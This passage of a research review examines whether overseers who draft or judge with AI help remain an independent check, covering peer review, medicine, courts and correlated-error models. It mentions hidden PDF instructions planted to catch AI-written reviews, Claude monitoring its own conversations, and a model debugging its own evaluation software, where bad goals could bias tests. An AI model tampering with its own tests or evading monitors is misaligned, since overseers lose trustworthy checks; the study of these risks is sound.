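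The averages and standard deviations reported by Kim and colleagues imply a 95% interval of −0.02 to +0.05 points for the permissive policy's effect on scores. Dividing by 0.22 gives a range of about −0.1 to +0.2 points for AI text. The 0.3-point gap at ICLR would be about 0.15 points on ICML's shorter scale, which is within this range, so the trial can't rule out an effect of that size.

The trial provides even less evidence about reviewers who let AI judge the paper. Both policies forbade this, so reviewers willing to break the rule may have done so under either. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 participants, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

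The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers' PDF files, telling any AI that read them to include two specific phrases in its output. This method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. It could catch only reviewers who had uploaded the file and kept both phrases, so it would probably have missed a reviewer who rewrote the AI's text.

### AI comments on finished reviews

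In a trial at ICLR 2025, AI commented on peer reviews only after people had submitted them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It then posted suggestions that the paper's authors and other reviewers could not see. The system had no access to the reviewer's scores, and the researchers did not design it to propose new criticisms.

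Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Changes in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, also not a significant difference.

The suggestions still affected what some reviewers asked for. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI offered two sample questions about applying the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer added both word for word. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. When the AI pointed out that the paper already reported this, the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama and a specific dataset instead.

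Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues drew these pairs from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure applies to reviews that changed a lot.

Writing their reviews first may have kept the AI from influencing the reviewers' scores, but the trial can't show this, because no group saw AI comments before writing. The AI comments also didn't include a recommendation on whether to accept the paper, so they contained little that would change a score. By contrast, a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a full draft gets an overall assessment as well as help with wording.

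### Doctors who edit AI replies

Many hospitals have systems that draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit. An early study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), compared doctors' own replies, the AI's drafts and the edited drafts. Six cancer specialists first answered simulated messages themselves, then edited replies by GPT-4 until they considered them fit to send.

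The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. When the researchers sorted the content into ten categories, the edited drafts were close to the AI drafts and clearly different from the doctors' own replies. Compared with the doctors' replies, the AI drafts contained more patient education, self-care advice and plans for what to do if symptoms changed. They were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination or to say what the doctor would do next.

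Doctors' replies also became more alike. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It rose from 0.10 for the doctors' own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. As with the annotators who saw the same suggested labels, some of this agreement probably came from the shared drafts.

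Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the AI's assessment as well as its phrasing. Some of the added content has a simpler explanation. A doctor who types 34 words may leave out self-care advice for lack of time and be glad to send it when an AI supplies it. The shortage of instructions to come in is more worrying, because a doctor who thinks a patient needs an examination should add that to any draft. But the study reports totals across all replies, which don't show how often a doctor dropped a recommendation they had made earlier. Every doctor also wrote unaided first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the edited replies.

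In 11 of 156 survey responses (7.1%), the doctors judged that the AI draft could cause severe harm if left unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of these drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

### Errors that doctors leave in

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one sent at least one reply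 with an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

The simulation had no group of doctors replying without AI, so it can't show whether the drafts increased the total number of errors. Doctors also make mistakes without AI, and a good draft might prevent some of them. The simulation does show that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct.

Missing content may be harder to catch than a false statement. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that an editor can correct an error on the page but has to think of missing content unprompted. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient conversations in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions that doctors would ask. A doctor who starts from such a draft would have to notice the missing question before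 adding it.

In everyday work, doctors can also ignore AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Health professionals at a New York hospital system used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at another hospital used the draft as a template 58% of the time, and that those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words. The 86% may reflect which drafts clinicians chose to use as well as how lightly they edited them, because they could discard a draft they disliked and start again.

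Measuring the overlap in wording can also miss important changes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies. In the study's examples, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive edits.

### When editing improves the document

The most direct comparison of edited AI drafts, unedited AI drafts and documents written without AI comes from a small trial in Kyoto. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned eye doctors to write discharge summaries and referral letters alone or to edit AI drafts. Seventeen doctors finished the task, which covered six simulated patients. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced rated the edited drafts highest on most aspects of quality and the unedited drafts lowest overall.

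The doctors therefore improved the AI's drafts, and working from those drafts seems to have improved the doctors' own work. Editing did not significantly change the time they needed. The AI in this trial mainly copied information from a patient's record into a template, so the doctors could check each statement against the record. A doctor replying to a worried patient has to judge how serious the symptoms are, and may find a bad judgement harder to spot than a wrong date.

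The trial was small, and its quality comparisons were exploratory. The Kyoto department had also helped develop the AI tool, and two of the raters had written the simulated records. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that people who edit AI drafts only approve them.

### Judges with a chatbot

Some courts in China use software that generates draft judgments, but the largest experiment on judges and generative AI took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave trial judges JudgeGPT, a chatbot that retrieves passages from Pakistani laws and rulings before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the chatbot and training in how to use it, 180 to receive the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course.

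The court records covered whole districts instead of individual judges, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of trained judges. A district with the median share resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, though the evidence for this is weak.

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for an explanation of a law, procedure or legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently made the decision and wanted the chatbot to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, they handed over more of the judgement, for example by asking for the right decision or for a full opinion with little input of their own. Training shifted their requests towards editing and summarising.

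The appeal rate is a poor test of whether the chatbot changed judges' verdicts. For example, the chatbot could make judges favour landlords over tenants without making the losing side more likely to appeal. Mehmood and colleagues also could not yet measure how often higher courts reversed the decisions. Researchers could test the chatbot's influence directly by giving judges the same case file with AI memos that recommend opposite outcomes, then comparing the verdicts.

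The evidence on written quality is limited too. A GPT model compared opinions that judges wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with the chatbot and training, against 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). But JudgeGPT also runs on GPT models, so the grader may have rated writing that resembled its own more highly. The judges also supplied the opinions as part of the course, and these may not have been typical of their work.

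American judges report much less AI drafting. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) describes a survey of 112 federal judges. In it, 30% said they used AI for legal research, but only 1.8%, about two judges, said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents. AI-assisted research can still influence a ruling, because the cases a judge reads help determine which arguments they consider.

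Official guidance relies heavily on judges to check AI output. Mehmood and colleagues report that Pakistan's Supreme Court told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references and preserve human oversight. A 2025 United Nations report recommended that judges remain responsible for any use of AI and receive training in it. Checking references would expose an invented case, but a judge could verify every citation in a draft without noticing that it omits rulings supporting the other side.

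### Automation bias and EU law

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

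| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Some of those images may also have been harder to read. The suggestions were categories, not written reports. The review notes that fluent text could make the bias worse by sounding more certain than it should, but found no study that had tested this directly.

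Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and the law, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias", especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

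Being aware of the bias may do little to prevent it, since warning people who wrote with a biased assistant did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Article 14 does not generally require overseers to reach a judgement before they see the AI's output, or to catch a minimum share of its errors.

It goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This should catch some lapses by one person, but both would be checking a match the same AI proposed.

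## Is an overseer who drafts with AI help still an independent check?

AI help often makes a single overseer more accurate, but it also makes their errors more like the AI's and more like those of colleagues who use the same AI. In one large experiment, seeing an AI's verdict with its reasoning improved people's ratings when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. An overseer who drafts with AI is therefore usually a weaker check than one who judges alone, although some work is too hard for people to judge alone.

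### A simple model

Suppose an overseer has to score a piece of work out of ten. Let *H* be the score they would give unaided, *A* the AI's score, and *w* the weight the AI gets, between 0 and 1. The overseer's verdict is

*J* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wA*.

If an overseer would have given a 5 but reads an AI draft that argues for an 8, and gives the AI half the weight (*w* = 0.5), they end up at 6.5. Even if they then rewrite every sentence of the draft, *w* may not change, so the score can stay at 6.5.

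If the errors of *H* and *A* are unrelated, neither tends to be too high or too low, and both have a variance (average squared error) of 1, then the variance of the verdict's error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*². When *w* is one half, this is 0.5, so the AI has made this overseer more accurate.

When several overseers use the same AI, their errors are correlated. Half of each verdict comes from the same *A*, so the errors of any two overseers have a covariance of 0.25 and, since each has a variance of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the verdicts of *n* overseers reduces their personal errors but not the AI's, so the variance of the average is 0.25 + 0.25/*n*. The table compares this with two alternatives.

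| Number of overseers | All unaided | All give the AI half the weight | All unaided, with the AI's score averaged in once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With one or two overseers, the AI's help reduces the error of the average. With more than three, the average is more accurate without help, and the variance with help stays at or above 0.25 however many overseers there are. The last column shows that the AI's score is still useful. The loss comes from counting it in every verdict. With five overseers, this gives the AI half the total weight and each person a tenth.

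### How many judges a panel is worth

Groups outperform individuals under two conditions, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026): each member must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Statisticians express the cost of correlation as an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the five aided overseers this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Averaging their verdicts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 equally accurate overseers with unrelated errors would. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand overseers would be worth fewer than two.

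In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

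Across three datasets, the effective number was between 2.2 and 2.5 for the AI panel and between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators. The human figures probably exaggerate people's independence, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

These figures describe people and AI models working separately. To find the effective number for its own AI-assisted overseers, an organisation would need to measure how often they made the same mistakes on cases with known answers.

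### Why disagreement becomes harder to see

An overseer's disagreements with an AI are often the most useful thing they produce. In the model, the difference between the verdict and the AI's score is

*J* − *A* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *A*),

so the AI's help shrinks every disagreement by the factor 1 − *w*. The overseer who would have been three points below the AI is now only 1.5 points below it.

Suppose a manager reviews every case in which the overseer and the AI differ by at least two points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the manager would review about 16% of cases when overseers work unaided, but only about 0.5% when they give the AI half the weight. The manager could easily conclude that the AI had improved. Scoring the AI against the aided overseers' verdicts would also be circular, as it was with the labels that Schroeder and colleagues collected.

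If *w* were known and constant, anyone could undo its effect by calculating

*H* = (*J* − *wA*) / (1 − *w*).

If the verdict is 6.5 and the AI's score is 8, giving the AI's score a weight *w* of one half implies the original unaided score of 5. But if *w* might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the unaided score could have been anywhere from 5.9 to 3.0. A score of 5.9 would be a minor difference of opinion, while 3.0 might be a reason to reject the work.

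The weight also varies from case to case. An overseer may give more weight to a fluent argument for a wrong answer than to a clumsy argument for a right one. Correcting every verdict by the average weight would leave the largest errors in the cases where the AI was most persuasive. A record of *H* would remove the need to guess, but few overseers write down a verdict before they read the draft. Even that record might not be fully independent, since people's first answers can drift towards an AI's after they have worked on many cases with it.

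*The Oracle's Fingerprint* comes close to estimating *w* in ordinary life. It followed 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus from before ChatGPT's release until early 2023. After adjustment for their general movement towards the true outcome, the forecasts moved about 2% of the way towards language models' predictions (95% interval −3% to 7%). But ChatGPT had been available for only a few months, and the site's combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models' predictions. Someone with less skill, or with a finished AI draft on screen, might give the AI far more weight.

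### Which AI gives the help

So far, *A* has been any AI. For oversight it matters how closely the helper's errors match those of the system under review. Call that correlation *c*. If the overseer's unaided errors are unrelated to both, the correlation between the overseer's errors and the reviewed system's is

*wc* / √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²),

or about 0.71*c* when *w* is one half.

Using another company's model doesn't guarantee a low *c*. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where AI models judged labels for products sold online, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The table shows what the model implies for these values.

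| Source of the help | Helper's errors and the reviewed system's | Overseer's errors and the reviewed system's |
|---|---|---|
| The system under review | 1 | 0.71 |
| Another company's model, with errors as similar as in forecasting | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| A model from another family, with errors as similar as in product labelling | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| A model with unrelated errors | 0 | 0 |

Even in the last row, where overseers are independent of the system they review, those who all use the same helper share its errors, so they are not independent of one another.

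Anthropic already uses Claude to help review Claude's own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, gives a priority score for human review and explains the assessment in a sentence. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures don't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

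The method mainly looks for misuse by users, so a shared error is less worrying than it would be if people relied on Claude to find faults in Claude. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises a case of that kind, in which Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating the same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad goals could use such access to influence the tests. The model above assumes errors are accidental, so it would understate the danger from a system that was trying to pass the tests.

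Help from a similar model can also bias an overseer in favour of the system under review. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

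An organisation could look for an AI helper that makes different errors, but such helpers may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among larger models and among models from the same company.

### When people cannot judge the work alone

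An overseer's independence is of little use if their judgements are inaccurate. A coin toss is independent of every AI system, but it can't tell good work from bad. The best argument for AI help is that people may be unable to judge difficult work without it, in which case there is no useful unaided judgement to protect.

Suppose the work is so hard that an overseer's unaided errors are typically three times as large as the AI's, which gives *H* a variance of 9. The average of five unaided overseers then has a variance of 1.8. If all five give the AI half the weight, the variance falls to 0.7, and matching that without AI would take 13 overseers. The gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from shared errors here.

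But gaining accuracy can mean losing nearly all independence. One such overseer would be most accurate if they gave the AI a weight of 0.9. Their verdict would then be slightly more accurate than the AI's, with a variance of 0.9, but its errors would have a correlation of 0.95 with the AI's. If the AI were the system under review, this overseer would hardly be a check on it.

Some investigations involve more material than people can read. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million file fragments. The METR team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to analyse the material, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI, the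 company they were investigating, for permission to process more text per minute. Without AI, they would have left most of the evidence unread.

Unaided judgement has weaknesses too. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a dilemma in using people to evaluate AI output. People who review an AI's proposed verdict tend to approve it, while people who score long answers without help get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go.

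*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI help improved people's judgement of unfamiliar subjects when the AI argued both sides. The study asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments. In the debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

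This comparison puts the single AI at a disadvantage, because the researchers assigned it true and false statements equally often, whereas most real assistants are right more than half the time. The gain from debate also started from a low baseline, partly because the researchers had balanced the numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each subject. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been chance.

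### Experiments on people who rate AI output

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI's help let people check AI output more accurately. People recruited online rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working without it.

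The fact-checker was less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. When the researchers used human majority votes for these sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives the raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
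|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without AI |
| Two versions of the AI's case, arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right, but they lost that benefit when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. In the model, evidence can reduce the error in *H* without adding the AI's conclusion to the rater's verdict. But the AI still chose the quotes, so a poor selection could mislead everyone who read it. Majority votes by raters who saw the evidence reached 91.3% overall accuracy on the 280 sentences.

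The debate format had no effect here, unlike in Carro and colleagues' study. These raters could search the web themselves and saw only one round of argument, which Jain and colleagues suspect they may have ignored.

The evidence also stopped improving ratings as the raters gained practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate without help (82.7%), and showing them the full output with the AI's confidence made them significantly less accurate. An organisation that tested AI help on new overseers could therefore keep using it after it had become useless or harmful.

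*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on a wider range of problems, including detecting deceptive AI behaviour. Across the eight datasets in the main comparison, GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of human participants 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items. The human majority was therefore right on fewer than a third of the items the AI got wrong, although it was right on half of all items. Many questions were hard for both, so human and AI errors were related, contrary to the model's assumption. The best current models are much stronger than GPT-5 mini, so there are probably fewer cases where people can correct them.

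Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the items on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but participants did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. Participants also favoured the first suggestion even when the second was correct, which is better evidence for anchoring.

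In another condition, the AI divided each problem into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with some factual problems but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI asked about the gardening advice but not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People answered the questions they received, which left out the issue they were supposed to judge. A weight on the AI's score cannot represent this kind of influence.

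### Accuracy and catching the AI's errors

The value of keeping human and AI verdicts separate depends on whether an organisation wants the highest average accuracy or wants people to catch the AI's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using more than 41,000 existing decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, a person saw the AI's recommendation and made the final decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person, also unaided, decided when the two disagreed.

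Separate verdicts were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. One reason is that people who received advice often gave it too little weight. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the unaided second person gave the same answer as the AI in 71% of such cases. Between 22% and 49% of cases required the second person, depending on the dataset.

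When the AI was wrong, however, separate verdicts were about 12 points less accurate than those of advised people and 17 points less accurate than those of people working alone. If the first person made the same mistake as the AI, the rule accepted it immediately. If the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed these losses on average. That average is less reassuring when an overseer's job is to catch a rare and serious AI error.

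These were yes-or-no decisions, mostly with simple AI predictions. A drafted verdict could influence people more, because it gives reasons along with the answer and may be the first opinion they see.

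## Which ways of working protect the writer's own judgement?

People who form a view before using AI produce more arguments of their own if they have enough time. Writing first doesn't reliably stop the AI from changing their verdict later, but it leaves a record of how much the verdict changed. Even an AI that only edits a finished text can change its meaning. There is little experimental evidence for most other remedies.

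Warnings did not reduce the shift in opinion among people who wrote with a biased assistant, so the remedies below change the order of the work or the kind of help the assistant gives.

### Writing first, with enough time

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company had contaminated the water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, then wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

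About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. The researchers also randomly assigned each person access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about how trustworthy a source was. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

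| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Document recall score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late scored higher, although no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The evidence is strong that extra time helped people who started alone more than it helped the others (*p* < 0.001 for the interaction), but weaker that starting alone produced better essays.

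In the 30-minute sessions, people who had the chatbot for the first 10 minutes then worked alone for 20, as long as the late group worked before getting the chatbot. With early access, people in these sessions made only 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than people in 10-minute sessions did. With late access, the difference was 1.80. Zhi and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's early answers limited people's later thinking.

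Late access also had an advantage over no access. With 30 minutes, both groups made about five valid arguments, but the late group's essays were less one-sided. The researchers saved each essay just before the chatbot became available, so they could see what people changed. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour, all of which the chatbot had also given. The chatbot probably influenced these essays, and made them more balanced. But the trial scored people's arguments, not their decisions, so it can't show whether writing first made anyone less likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

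A smaller trial gave a similar result for ideas. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people for ideas supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, while the others first had to write three ideas alone. Those who started alone had ideas less similar to the AI's (0.65 against 0.90) and felt more ownership of the result. They also took about two minutes longer than the other group, which finished in under ten minutes.

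The design itself explains part of the lower similarity, because the AI couldn't have influenced the first three ideas. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether people resist AI ideas after committing to their own. For an overseer, though, the same rule of writing first guarantees that some of the recorded reasons came before the AI's.

### Does a first commitment prevent influence or only measure it?

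If an overseer records an unaided score *H*, sees the AI's score *A* and then gives a final verdict *J*, anyone can calculate the weight they gave the AI:

*w* = (*J* − *H*) / (*A* − *H*).

Psychologists use the term "weight of advice" for how far people move from their initial judgement towards the advice they receive. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, and a study in which general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54% of the way.

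In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated it again with an AI's figure on screen. The experts became more accurate overall, but the AI's figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's figure was.

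Both results probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made the estimates twice without AI. Some experts would have crossed the threshold anyway on a second look. An expert who ignored the AI could have moved towards its figure by getting closer to the truth. Comparing final judgements with recorded first ones therefore measures the AI's influence properly only if some people judge the same cases twice without AI.

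After two weeks, the experts may also have forgotten their first answers. A commitment might work better if people could see their first answer and had to explain any change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers slight evidence for this. Each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. But this was a correlation among 27 people, and making people write down an answer may not make them more confident in it.

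Practising alone on earlier cases does not replace judging each new case before seeing the AI's answer, since participants in Vicente and Matute's study adopted the AI's errors even after judging 40 cases unaided.

Judging first can also reduce accuracy when the AI is the better judge. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after answering questions about difficult cases. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (*p* = 0.026). The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so following it was usually a good choice.

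The trial also showed that a person's first answer can influence the AI. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. The researchers ran this comparison after noticing the problem, but the difference is large. An overseer who wants a second opinion from an AI should leave their own answer out of the prompt.

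### When the AI only polishes the text

Writing first gives little protection if an AI then rewrites the result. Abdulhai and colleagues tested AI editing on essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had argued for or against self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so they could compare the AI revisions with the students' own.

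The models revised the students' essays under five instructions, which ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay. On a map of meaning based on embeddings, the students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models moved the essays further and in a common direction, into an area that contained no human essays. Even with the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students' revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

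Asking an AI to revise for grammar could reverse a writer's claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to revise the text for grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

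The experiment is weaker evidence against light editing than it first appears. The "minimal" prompt in the paper's appendix was an instruction to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which goes well beyond making corrections. The expert feedback also covered claims and evidence, so including it with a request to fix grammar could prompt a model to change the argument. On one embedding measure, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without the feedback, compared with 0.042 for the OpenAI model and 0.033 for the Google model when the feedback was included.

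Small average distances aren't fully reassuring either, because swapping two words can reverse a text's conclusion while barely changing its embedding. Writers may not notice such a change. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, people altered the AI's version of their political opinion only 23% of the time. A safer method would be to ask the AI for a list of errors and correct them by hand, because the AI then never produces a new version of the text. This takes longer, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not test it.

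### Criticism and criteria instead of answers

Presenting an AI's answer differently does not remove its influence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they appeared as labels, written reasoning or highlighted passages. When participants saw only a wrong label, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and people recruited online 76% of the time. People without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

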